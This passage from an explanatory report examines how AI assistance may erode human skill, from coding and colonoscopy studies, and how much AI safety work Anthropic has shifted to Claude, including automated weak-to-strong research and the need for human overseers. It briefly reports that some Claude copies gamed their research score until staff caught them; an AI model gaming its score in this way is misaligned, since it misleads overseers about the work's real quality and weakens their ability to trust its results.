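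Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole task tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more. But people chose how to use it, so the higher scorers may have been more curious engineers. The trial also tested what people learned in about an hour, not whether experts lose skills they already have.

Newer experiments support the same conclusion. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as arithmetic, people who then worked without it did worse and gave up sooner than those who had never had it.

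The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas. The doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If AI caused the fall, though, a skill that these doctors had built over thousands of examinations declined within a few months.

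*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes a chemical company whose new central control room gave less control than expected. Experienced operators had been noticing new smells and changes of sound as they walked around the plant, which they couldn't do from the control room. An evaluator who reads only an AI model's summaries of transcripts is in a similar position. Shaw also cites a report that Ford tried to replace people with AI, lost critical knowledge, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

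Better models don't necessarily make up for weaker checking. Suppose a model makes 200 safety decisions a month and gets 5% wrong. If staff catch 60% of those 10 errors, 4 get through. A better model gets only 3% wrong, but if staff have stopped practising and catch 20% of those 6 errors, nearly 5 get through. The developer would see its model's accuracy improve while its releases became slightly less safe.

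In a company report that Winsome Marketing quotes, an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark doesn't show that the company's staff are losing skill, but it suggests that they notice the problem mainly when something goes wrong.

### How much safety judgement has moved into models?

AI models already do much of the routine work, such as grading test runs, searching transcripts for cheating and writing test scenarios. They are also starting to make research decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's in past research sessions. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*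 explains that the comparison used sessions in which the researcher was about to make a mistake. Claude might do much worse against the same researchers when they are making good choices.

Anthropic has also had Claude do safety research. In April 2026 nine copies of Claude worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. A strong model loses some of its ability when a weaker model supervises its training, and the score was the share of that loss recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week, and the copies of Claude recovered 97% in about five days. Some of the copies also found ways to game the score, which staff had to catch. The best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

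That experiment gave the agents a clear score to improve. Outside evidence of faster progress is also limited to tasks with clear goals. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. METR cautions that much of the evidence it couldn't publish has several plausible interpretations.

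Models have made less progress at deciding what the task should be. METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November, and Anthropic cautioned in June that Claude hadn't shown the taste to choose which problems matter most. So far, models seem to have taken over much of the safety work where someone has already decided what counts as a right answer, but staff still make most of those decisions. That could change quickly, since Claude's score on choosing the next step rose by 13 points in five months.

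Even if models learn to do safety work well, a developer would have reason to keep people who can do it too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that because alignment remains uncertain, developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Overseers need enough skill to recognise when the model is wrong, and the model's own weights can't provide an independent check, so the developer will still depend on people, who can resign.
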